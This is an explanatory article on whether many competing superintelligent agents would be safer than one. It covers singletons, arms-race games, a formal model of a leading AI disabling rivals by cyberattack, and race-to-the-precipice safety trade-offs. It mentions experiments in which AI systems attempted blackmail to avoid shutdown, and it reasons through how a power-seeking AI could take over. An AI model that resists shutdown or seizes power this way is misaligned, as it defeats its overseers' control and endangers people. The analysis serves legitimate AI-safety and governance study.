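# Multipolar futures: would many competing superintelligent agents be safer or more dangerous than one?

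## What is a multipolar future?

A multipolar future is one in which several superintelligent agents, or several powers that command such agents, are similarly strong and none can overrule the rest. The alternative is a future with one supreme decision-maker. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about which is more likely and which would be better for people, partly because they use the same words for different things.

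A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The wording varies between authors. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) count only economically relevant domains, and say nobody is certain such a system is possible.

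*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it should serve want or value. A capable system is not necessarily aligned. In the law article *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point to experiments in which existing AI systems, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. They expect gaps between what humans want and what AIs do to persist until the alignment problem is solved, which may never happen.

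A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one power to dominate all others if it chooses. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner control the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. If one power has such an advantage, the world is not multipolar even if that power chooses not to dominate, because the others keep their independence only by its permission.

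### One power at the top

The alternative to a multipolar future is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He took the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

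A singleton could be a dictator, an all-seeing machine or a democratic world republic. It could also be a self-enforcing moral code. If enough agents gave preferential treatment to others who followed the code, and could tell who did, holdouts would find it in their interest to join. A singleton can also be internally diverse, and Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where many people pursue their own unrelated goals. A superintelligent machine in this role might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost invisible in daily life.

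Bostrom's concept of a singleton is so broad that the claim that only a singleton can solve certain problems is nearly true by definition. On his account, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and his earlier paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) lists "a stable alliance of leading powers" among the possible forms. So if ten rival powers signed a treaty that none of them could ever break, he could say that they had formed a singleton. A more interesting question, which remains open, is whether independent powers could reach and keep such an arrangement without one of them first dominating the others.

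### Poles

A *multipolar outcome* is a lasting situation in which several top-level powers exist and none can overrule all the others. Its opposite is a unipolar outcome. Looser definitions are common. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the term only as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That might include a few weeks in which two laboratories are evenly matched before one wins, but people debating whether many powers are safer than one don't mean such a brief period.

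Each of the top-level powers is a *pole*. A pole may be an AI system, a company, a state or a coalition, and it can be hard to decide what qualifies. Arbel and his co-authors tell a story set in 2030 in which someone asks an AI agent to speed up their home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to probe the router. Together they end up using a defence contractor's network, and the FBI comes to the door. It is unclear how many AI actors were involved. The original and its copies could count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each has its own task and memory. The whole group might also count as one because it worked together.

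Arbel and colleagues want the law to establish two kinds of identity for AI. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents themselves, by looking for stable units with coherent goals of their own. The paper is about liability, but the same approach can be used to count poles, because it is based on goals and control rather than the number of programs running. A million copies of a model that all work for one government are one pole. Two hostile governments that each run copies of the same model are two poles, though a flaw from the shared training could make both sides' systems fail at once (a *correlated failure*). A company is not a pole if its government can seize it at will, however good its models are.

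Multipolar futures also differ in whether humans direct the poles or the AIs act for themselves. Much of the literature on races between countries assumes that humans direct them. Roussel and his co-authors, for example, model two states that each choose whether to continue towards superintelligence or pause. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, instead ask whether one or several superintelligences will shape the future when these systems act autonomously to gain and keep power. In their scenarios the AIs are the poles, and humanity is at best a minor partner in a coalition. The claim that a multipolar world would be safer therefore means different things in the two cases. It depends mostly on how governments and companies behave and whether they can trust one another if humans are in charge, but on how many AIs are aligned and how they treat each other and us if AIs are.

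One case can also turn into the other. According to Arbel and his co-authors, an AI's objectives come from its training, its instructions and its accumulated memories, which no human fully controls or observes. A pole could begin as a state with an obedient system, and the system could later become the main actor.

Multipolar futures also differ in their number of poles. At one end is an oligopoly, a handful of AIs or AI-commanding powers that know and watch one another. At the other is a world of countless AIs, none of which matters much individually, trading in a market or fighting over scarce resources. Game theory can model how a few players reason about one another, but economics and evolutionary theory work better for millions, because outcomes then depend on which kinds of agent earn more or copy themselves faster. Duettmann, in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, treats the number of poles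 as a spectrum, with a few nationalised projects or a broad array of firms and non-profits somewhere in the middle. Roussel and his co-authors justify having only two players by the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. That seems reasonable for a model of the race itself, but it is of little use for a world in which the finished systems have spread.

### Where the idea comes from

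Both sides of the comparison go back to the 1990s. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson wrote an essay on a world where "uploads" come first. These are human minds scanned and run as software, so they can be copied. In 1998 he wrote a model of competitive space colonisation. Bostrom drew on both. In a 2004 paper, which had circulated as a draft since May 2001, he argued that unchecked competition might eliminate what people value and that only a singleton could then change its course. In the short note that defines the term, dated 2005 and published in a journal in 2006, he judged it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

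Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the question to a wide readership and discussed multipolar scenarios in chapter 11. The chapter's opening pages deal more with wages and population than with war. They discuss what happens to human workers when cheap digital substitutes arrive, and to average income when those substitutes can multiply at will. In *Superintelligence 17* (2015), a reading-group guide to those pages, Katja Grace remarked that Bostrom's brief treatment of multipolar outcomes probably did not reflect a broader consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. She named Hanson as perhaps the most vocal advocate of the opposite view. Her summary also notes that multipolar outcomes are harder to predict than the actions of a singleton, because one has to know how the powers interact as well as what each wants and can do.

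Bostrom's case for a good singleton rests on four coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. They might fall into arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. They might race to settle space and burn up the *cosmic commons*, the matter and energy beyond Earth that nobody yet owns. (A *commons* is a resource that many can use and nobody can close off, so one user's gain is partly the others' loss.) One state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else. And *selection*, the process by which kinds of agent that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up more of the population, might produce a terrible outcome. The third problem is an odd one to include, since whoever holds a decisive lead may well become a singleton. Bostrom replies that a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits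 more fairly. He also argues against singletons, chiefly because if one goes bad, the whole civilisation does too.

### Two games

Of the items on that list, people argue most about the arms race, usually over which of two simple games the powers are playing. In both games, powers A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or to arm, without knowing what the other will do. Arming can stand for stockpiling weapons or for rushing to build a superintelligence. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each side, with A's first.

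In the *prisoner's dilemma* the numbers look like this:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by arming. Arming is better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both arm and get 1 each, though both could have had 3. Greater confidence that B will restrain doesn't change A's best choice. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from restraining and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from arming, which is 1 more for every value of *p*.

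Game theorists call an outcome a *Nash equilibrium* when no player could have done better by changing only their own move. Mutual arming is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game dates from early 1950, when two researchers had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

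The *stag hunt* changes the numbers only a little:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B arms, A should still arm, because arming gets it 2 and restraining gets it 0. But if B restrains, A now gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by arming. The same holds for B, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual arming is also an equilibrium, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If *p* is the chance that B restrains, A can expect 4*p* from restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from arming, so it should restrain only if it thinks *p* is above two-thirds. The threshold is higher if restraining alone has a worse outcome. If it meant subjugation, scored at −6 instead of 0, A would need to be more than eight-ninths sure that B would restrain.

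The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, though any one of them could leave to catch a passing hare alone. In the simplest version, the hare is worth the same whatever the others do. In the table above, the payoff for going it alone is slightly higher when the other side holds back (3 rather than 2). Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt*, also counts this variant as a stag hunt because it has the same tension between risk and mutual benefit. According to *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation between artificial agents, players fail to cooperate in the stag hunt out of fear, and in the prisoner's dilemma out of both fear and greed.

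The popular case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own premises that it is a stag hunt. If the first superintelligence really gave its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals might attack to stop the project, and losing control of something that powerful would threaten the country that built it. Arming alone is then worth less than mutual restraint, which turns the first table into the second.

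Roussel and colleagues are more cautious, and probably right to be. In their model, the answer depends on how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with the value of winning safely, how far ahead the leader is, and how much the winner takes. In some settings, a race is the only stable outcome. Others produce a problem of trust, and some match neither table, such as one where the leader pauses and the laggard races. They also stress that states act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one.

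The two games also call for different remedies. The prisoner's dilemma above requires a change in the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for arming would make restraint the better choice for each side, whatever the other did. A singleton could impose that penalty, while independent powers would have to create it among themselves, for instance by threatening retaliation. In the stag hunt, each side only has to become sure enough that the other will cooperate, so no penalty is needed. That assurance calls for some form of *credible commitment*, a promise or threat that others believe because its maker could not or would not go back on it.

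## Would one system win, or would there be many?

Both games need at least two powers. If the first superintelligence could shut out its rivals before any of them was strong enough to resist, there would be only one power. Whether it could do so depends on how far behind the rivals are, how quickly it can act against them and how quickly they can protect themselves.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this into a formal model in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft the two philosophers posted for comments. No published version seems to have replaced it. The model's forecasts are only as good as the guesses that go into them, but it is useful for seeing what someone has to believe to expect a single winner.

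### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has two AIs that seek power and can improve themselves. Each AI's *takeoff* lasts from when it comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The leader wants to remove anyone who could interfere with its plans, so it starts preparing an attack as soon as its takeoff ends. The follower expects this and prepares a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place, and the model assumes that a finished defence always stops an attack.

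There are four durations: takeoff time (TT), the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's (LT), attack time (AT) and defence time (DT). Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike at TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT.

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

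AT < LT + DT.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 20, and the follower is 15 days behind. The leader strikes 30 days after its takeoff and wins, because the follower's defence wouldn't be ready until day 35. If the follower were only five days behind, its defence would be ready on day 25 and both would survive. So the follower has to prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by enough to make up the lag.

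Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of getting a probability from guesses about them. The first uses only the order of the durations from shortest to longest. If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins even with no lag. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the follower has finished its takeoff. Four of the six possible orders meet at least one of these conditions. The sample probabilities below are for someone who expects a lag of months and attack and defence times of days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

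| Order, longest first | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | one winner |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | one winner |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | one winner |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | one winner |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | depends on the exact times |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because in the last two rows the attack time is the longest of the three but may still be shorter than the other two combined.

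The second method gives each duration a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculates the probability that LT + DT − AT is positive.

| Mean lag | Mean attack time | Mean defence time | Mean of LT + DT − AT | Standard deviation | Probability of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 57 | 3.3 | about 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | −12 | 4.4 | about 0.003 |

In the first row, the individual standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1, which combine to √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. Zero is then 17 standard deviations below the mean, so a single winner is practically certain. In the second row, the individual standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1, and zero is 2.75 combined standard deviations above the mean. The calculation treats the three durations as independent, but they probably aren't, because an AI that is unusually quick at planning attacks is likely to be quick at planning defences too.

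Orders in which the lag is longer than the attack time account for 0.91 of the 0.92, so the figure mostly follows from the assumption that attacks take days and rivals are months behind. In support of long lags, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that capabilities might grow in unpredictable jumps, leaving a long wait between the first AI to make a jump and the second. More projects would shorten the lag by filling the gap. In support of slow defences, they cite cybersecurity work suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little.

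### What the model leaves out

The simple version rests on eight assumptions. The rest of the draft drops the first four.

| Assumption | Later in the draft |
|---|---|
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | dropped |
| Each acts as soon as it can, whatever the odds | dropped |
| Each knows which of them is ahead | dropped |
| There are only two AIs | dropped |
| An attack succeeds exactly when the target has no finished defence | kept |
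| There is only one round | kept |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen to do | kept |
| They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining | kept |

If the AIs weigh the odds, whether the leader attacks depends partly on how bad failure would be. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving the follower alone at 20 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if it thinks its chance of victory is above 20 per cent. If retaliation or lost trade lowered the value of a failed attack to −80, it would need a chance above about 56 per cent. If failing were no worse than never having tried, any chance of victory would justify attacking. The follower's decision is easier, because spending resources on defence is much less bad than being permanently disempowered. It should defend itself if it has even a small chance of finishing in time.

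Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that letting either AI attack or defend changes little. The follower's attack succeeds only if AT + LT < DT, and if the follower tries, the leader may hit it while it has no defence.

It matters more whether the AIs know who is ahead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, an attack takes two months and a defence takes four. The leader's attack would succeed, because 2 is less than 6 + 4. The follower's would fail, because 2 + 6 is more than 4. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind therefore has only about an even chance of winning by attacking, and it could also be attacked itself. Both are reasons to defend. The draft therefore suggests preventing AIs from learning their rivals' capabilities and their own position.

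This advice is risky if humans are in charge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats uncertainty about the balance of power as a danger because it comes with fear of being overtaken. Political scientists often argue that better information prevents wars by helping the two sides reach a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this, but their model rules out deals. If deals are possible, secrecy could easily do more harm than good.

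Adding more AIs also makes a multipolar outcome more likely, because the leader has to beat all of them and divide its resources between the attacks. If it had an independent 92 per cent chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating all five would be 66 per cent. The chances wouldn't be independent, though. Rivals far behind also add little, because the leader has plenty of time to deal with them, so one rival close behind probably does more to prevent a single winner than ten that are a year behind.

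The most doubtful assumption the draft keeps is that a finished defence always holds, however strong the attacker is. The claim that takeoff time doesn't matter depends on this assumption. Bostrom imagined a takeoff with nine slow months followed by three fast ones, and a project that starts six months before its nearest rival. That project reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival enters the fast stage. He thought this would give the first project a decisive strategic advantage. In the simple model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference, because the leader's greater capability doesn't help it get through a finished defence.

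Bostrom's view seems more plausible, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of takeoff matters again if outcomes are uncertain. They mention a formula from the economics of conflict in which the leader's chance of success is C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m). C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower devote to the conflict, and *m* sets how strongly an advantage in computing power affects the outcome. A leader with twice the follower's computing power wins two times in three if *m* is 1, and about 94 per cent of the time if *m* is 4.

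Takeoff time also cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. If the leader needs 12 months and a follower that starts three months later needs only eight, the follower finishes first. A careful developer could lose its lead this way, because aligning a system may slow it down or make it less capable.

Humans may also be the ones who decide whether to attack. A company with an obedient AI might not want to disable its competitors, and its government might not let it. Defence may depend on human decisions too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. If a country's defence depended on a new treaty, its defence time could be years, even if its AIs could patch software in hours.

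### How a small lead could become permanent

The lag is an input to the model, but the usual argument for a single winner is that the lead would grow. An AI that is good at AI research helps build one that is even better at it, and so on. The leader enters this loop first and pulls away. How far ahead it gets depends on the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much faster an AI improves as it becomes more capable.

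Suppose the leader starts six months before the follower and is four times as capable when the follower starts. Each AI's capability follows the same path from its own start. Here are three such paths, with *t* in months since that start.

| Speed of improvement grows with | Capability after *t* months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of capability | (1 + *t*/6)² | falls to 1.2 times by month 60 |
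| capability | 2^(*t*/3) | stays at 4 times |
| the square of capability | 8/(8 − *t*) | 13 times at month 7.5, 61 times at month 7.9 |

With diminishing returns, as in the first row, the leader and follower end up nearly equal in capability, even though the follower never makes up the six months. In the last row, the leader's capability goes to infinity in month 8. A real system would run short of chips and electricity first, but by then it might be too far ahead for the follower to catch up.

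In the middle case, ordinary exponential growth, the leader can still have an enormous advantage if capability doubles quickly. The ratio of its capability to its rival's stays constant at 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. With a four-month lead, the leader is twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, 16 times as capable if it doubles every month, and more than 100,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

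If each round of self-improvement requires training a new model for three to six months, a four-month lead is worth about one round. Early arguments for an explosive takeoff often pictured a program rewriting itself in rounds of hours or even seconds. Today's AIs are slower because each step of their reasoning takes a huge amount of computation and developers need time to obtain more chips and power. Other kinds of improvement could be faster. Changing the software around a model takes much less time than training a new one, and a future AI might learn new skills without retraining.

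The returns to self-improvement are harder to judge because nobody has seen the full loop in operation. The way models improve with scale suggests diminishing returns, since each further cut of the same size in a model's error has required multiplying the training resources. That is weak evidence about an AI that redesigns its own training methods, but it counts somewhat against the last row of the table.

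*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) gives arguments for and against a single winner. A rival that closely watches the leader still needs time to switch to the leader's better method, and by then it may be too late. An AI might also expand without the disloyalty found in large human organisations, because its parts all have the same interests. (This is less clear if copies with different tasks and memories can come to want different things.) On the other side, a slow takeoff gives rivals time for breakthroughs of their own. An AI only slightly less capable than the leader might also be able to resist it, so the first superintelligence doesn't automatically have a decisive strategic advantage.

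For one system to win, the leader has to turn its intelligence into control before the others catch up. Some methods look too slow for a lead of a few months. Winning elections takes years, and earning enough money to buy up the world's chips would probably take too long as well. A cyberattack on a rival's training run could be much faster. It could delete the model or introduce small faults that the rival's engineers would struggle to find.

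An actor that could cripple a rival laboratory could not necessarily overrule a nuclear-armed state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes between an advantage that lets a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact and a "strategic monopoly" that would leave them at its mercy. A technology that made submarines visible, for example, might help a state gain such a monopoly. The paper suggests that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence could be as overwhelming to its adversaries as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

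*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy think tank IAPS, is more sceptical that the first superintelligence would dominate. Even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary noticed and intervened, because a state can keep its command systems cut off from outside networks. A takeoff over months or years would probably give a rival state such as China time to respond. The first superintelligence might therefore be the only one for some time without ruling the world. The world would still be multipolar if other states could refuse its owner's demands.

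### How close the field is now

No AI developer has had a long lead recently, at least with the models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. The longest stay in that period was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1.

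These figures are for models, not companies. A company that overtakes its own best model stays in front, so a competitor may take longer than seven weeks to catch up.

Another way to measure the gap is to compare the best closed models with the best *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. This gives an idea of how long only the leading companies have a capability.

| Comparison | Gap |
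|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, earlier estimate | 3 months, about 7 points |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which compares GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. The larger gap in cyber capabilities matters here because a cyberattack is one of the few ways a leader could disable its rivals quickly.

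A four-month gap doesn't mean that the best open model will match today's best closed model in four months. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. The 3.4 months measures how long ago a closed model reached 51, not how long it will take to close the remaining nine points.

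Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number also hides differences between skills. He expects open models to remain in perpetual catch-up. None of these comparisons includes systems that companies use internally but haven't released. If AI is speeding up AI research anywhere, it is probably happening inside those companies first.

So far, the public figures don't suggest a runaway loop. If the leader's advantage were feeding on itself, one developer's models should stay in front for longer and progress at the top should accelerate. Instead, the lead has changed hands often, and the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by a fairly steady 15 points or so a year since April 2024. Inputs have grown rapidly over a similar period. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI. Steady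 progress from rapidly growing inputs is what we would expect under diminishing returns, though a point on the index isn't a natural unit of capability, so a steady rise in points could hide an acceleration in something more important.

Close competition today doesn't mean that there would be several winners. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, suppose an attack takes 150 days, a defence takes 75 and the follower is 51 days behind, about the median stay at the top of Epoch's index. The defence is ready on day 126, before the attack finishes, so both survive. If both AIs plan and act ten times faster but the lag stays at 51 days, the attack takes 15 days and the defence 7.5, and the follower loses before it has finished its takeoff.

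Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the same calculation in reverse to support one of their proposals, limiting the resources that AIs can use. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75, while the lag stays at 51, so the follower survives.

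A short lag therefore protects the follower only if an attack takes even longer, or if the lag shrinks as everything else speeds up. The lag might shrink, because followers could also use AI to speed up their research, or could steal the leader's model. It might also grow, if the leader stopped releasing its best systems and used them to build the next ones. Data on public models isn't enough to tell which would happen. A sudden jump in capability would be surprising given the steady progress so far, as IAPS notes, but one jump during a close race could be enough for a single system to win.

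## Does a race to build superintelligence make it more dangerous?

A developer with a rival close behind can work faster and protect its lead by spending less time on safety. If the rival does the same, neither gets further ahead, but whichever system comes first is more likely to go wrong. The added risk depends on how many competitors there are, how much they mind losing to each other and how well they know their own position in the race.

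### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI, and much of the later work on AI races builds on it. Each of *n* teams has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

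A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up just over a tenth of its safety. If µ is 5, the strongest possible team can take every precaution and still beat a very weak one that takes none.

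Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, which would give it almost a one-in-five chance of a successful AI. B would prefer this to letting A win, so A has to be less careful. At a safety level of 0.3, A's score is 1.2, and B can't get ahead even by taking no precautions. A therefore wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 1 or more, A could have taken every precaution.

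The model has a formula for the overall chance of disaster at each of three levels of information. If µ is 2, the formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information about the teams' capabilities all make a disaster more likely. A team that knows nothing about its position has a reason to be careful, because it might already be winning, and then cutting corners would only endanger its own success. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, because it will probably lose the race anyway. If the teams know everyone's capability, a leader with a close rival knows it must cut corners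 to stay ahead.

One exception is that adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If every team knows every capability, the risk instead rises from 10 to 22 per cent, because the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. Another exception is that complete information can be safer than partial information when both skill and enmity matter little.

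Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them, for example through joint projects. They are more hesitant about secrecy, since it can get in the way of agreements that would end the race. It would also be hard to make developers ignorant of their own capability again. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could say that developers were effectively ignorant of it, because nobody knew which route would lead to powerful AI. Today, leading developers can compare their models on public tests within days of release. The lead on those tests is short, and in the model, a short lead that everyone knows about is dangerous.

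This is an argument against having many racers, which is different from an argument against having many powers afterwards. A race among twenty reckless projects could end with a single ruler, and fifty independent powers could emerge in a world that began with only two careful projects.

### When it pays to hold back

In the precipice model, nobody can stay out of the race, and a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds. It assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, a system that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses only whether to accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks, both are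 likely to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a later RAND model that adds dangers that accumulate over time, which could also create conditions for cooperation.

When countries can choose not to build superintelligence, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if each would want to build while the other held back, and a stag hunt if each would race only against a rival that was racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, works out the point at which the race changes from one game to the other.

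Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its system, *W* the value of winning safely and *D* the harm done by losing control. If nobody builds, each side gets 0. If one side builds alone, it can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative, and holding back is better, when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because the threshold is for the case where the rival isn't building.

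The fear of losing does affect how much trust a country needs. Suppose losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, and each side has an even chance if both race. A country should then hold back if its confidence that the other will hold back is above (1 − *q*)*W* / *qD*. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

| Chance of losing control | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
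|---|---|---|
| 5% | prisoner's dilemma | no confidence is enough |
| 12% | stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | stag hunt | 44% |
| 30% | stag hunt | 26% |

Katzke and Futerman make the same point about treaties. The more dangerous the race is, the less sure each side has to be that the other is complying, so inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation. At 12 per cent, though, a country would still need to be very sure, so governments that think the danger is real but modest would get little reassurance from this.

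*D* and *W* also reflect what a decision-maker cares about, which may not be what is good for a country or for humanity. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. A state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. If it thought there was also an independent 10 per cent chance that its project would provoke a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be 19 per cent and the decision would be close. A reader commenting on the August essay suggested that a leader who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing might, for personal reasons, put a very high value on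 getting it soon.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

Roussel and colleagues calculate when two states racing to build superintelligence would pause. They find that a state would have to fear the technology much more to pause even if its rival carried on than to pause only if its rival did too.

In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Racing also gives a state a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. The harm from losing control, *C*, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the winner takes everything and the states are fairly certain that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

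| Decision | States evenly matched | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | any value |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

When the states are evenly matched, both race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, and each pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

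When one state has a clear lead, the race is no longer a stag hunt. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower uses the pause to catch up, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, the leader's pause is enough to make the follower pause too. A state that is far ahead can therefore stop first, while a state that is behind would have to be far more frightened to stop alone.

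The thresholds fall if losing the race is less terrible or if states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. For evenly matched states, doubling the model's measure of uncertainty reduces the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

These thresholds are probably too optimistic. With a 15 per cent risk, the August essay's formula would require losing control to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 here. The difference arises because a pause in the model only delays superintelligence, and someone still gets it safely in the end. A real pause might last for decades, or end with the safety problem only partly solved. The model also treats the race as a single decision by two states. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder, as the precipice model suggests.

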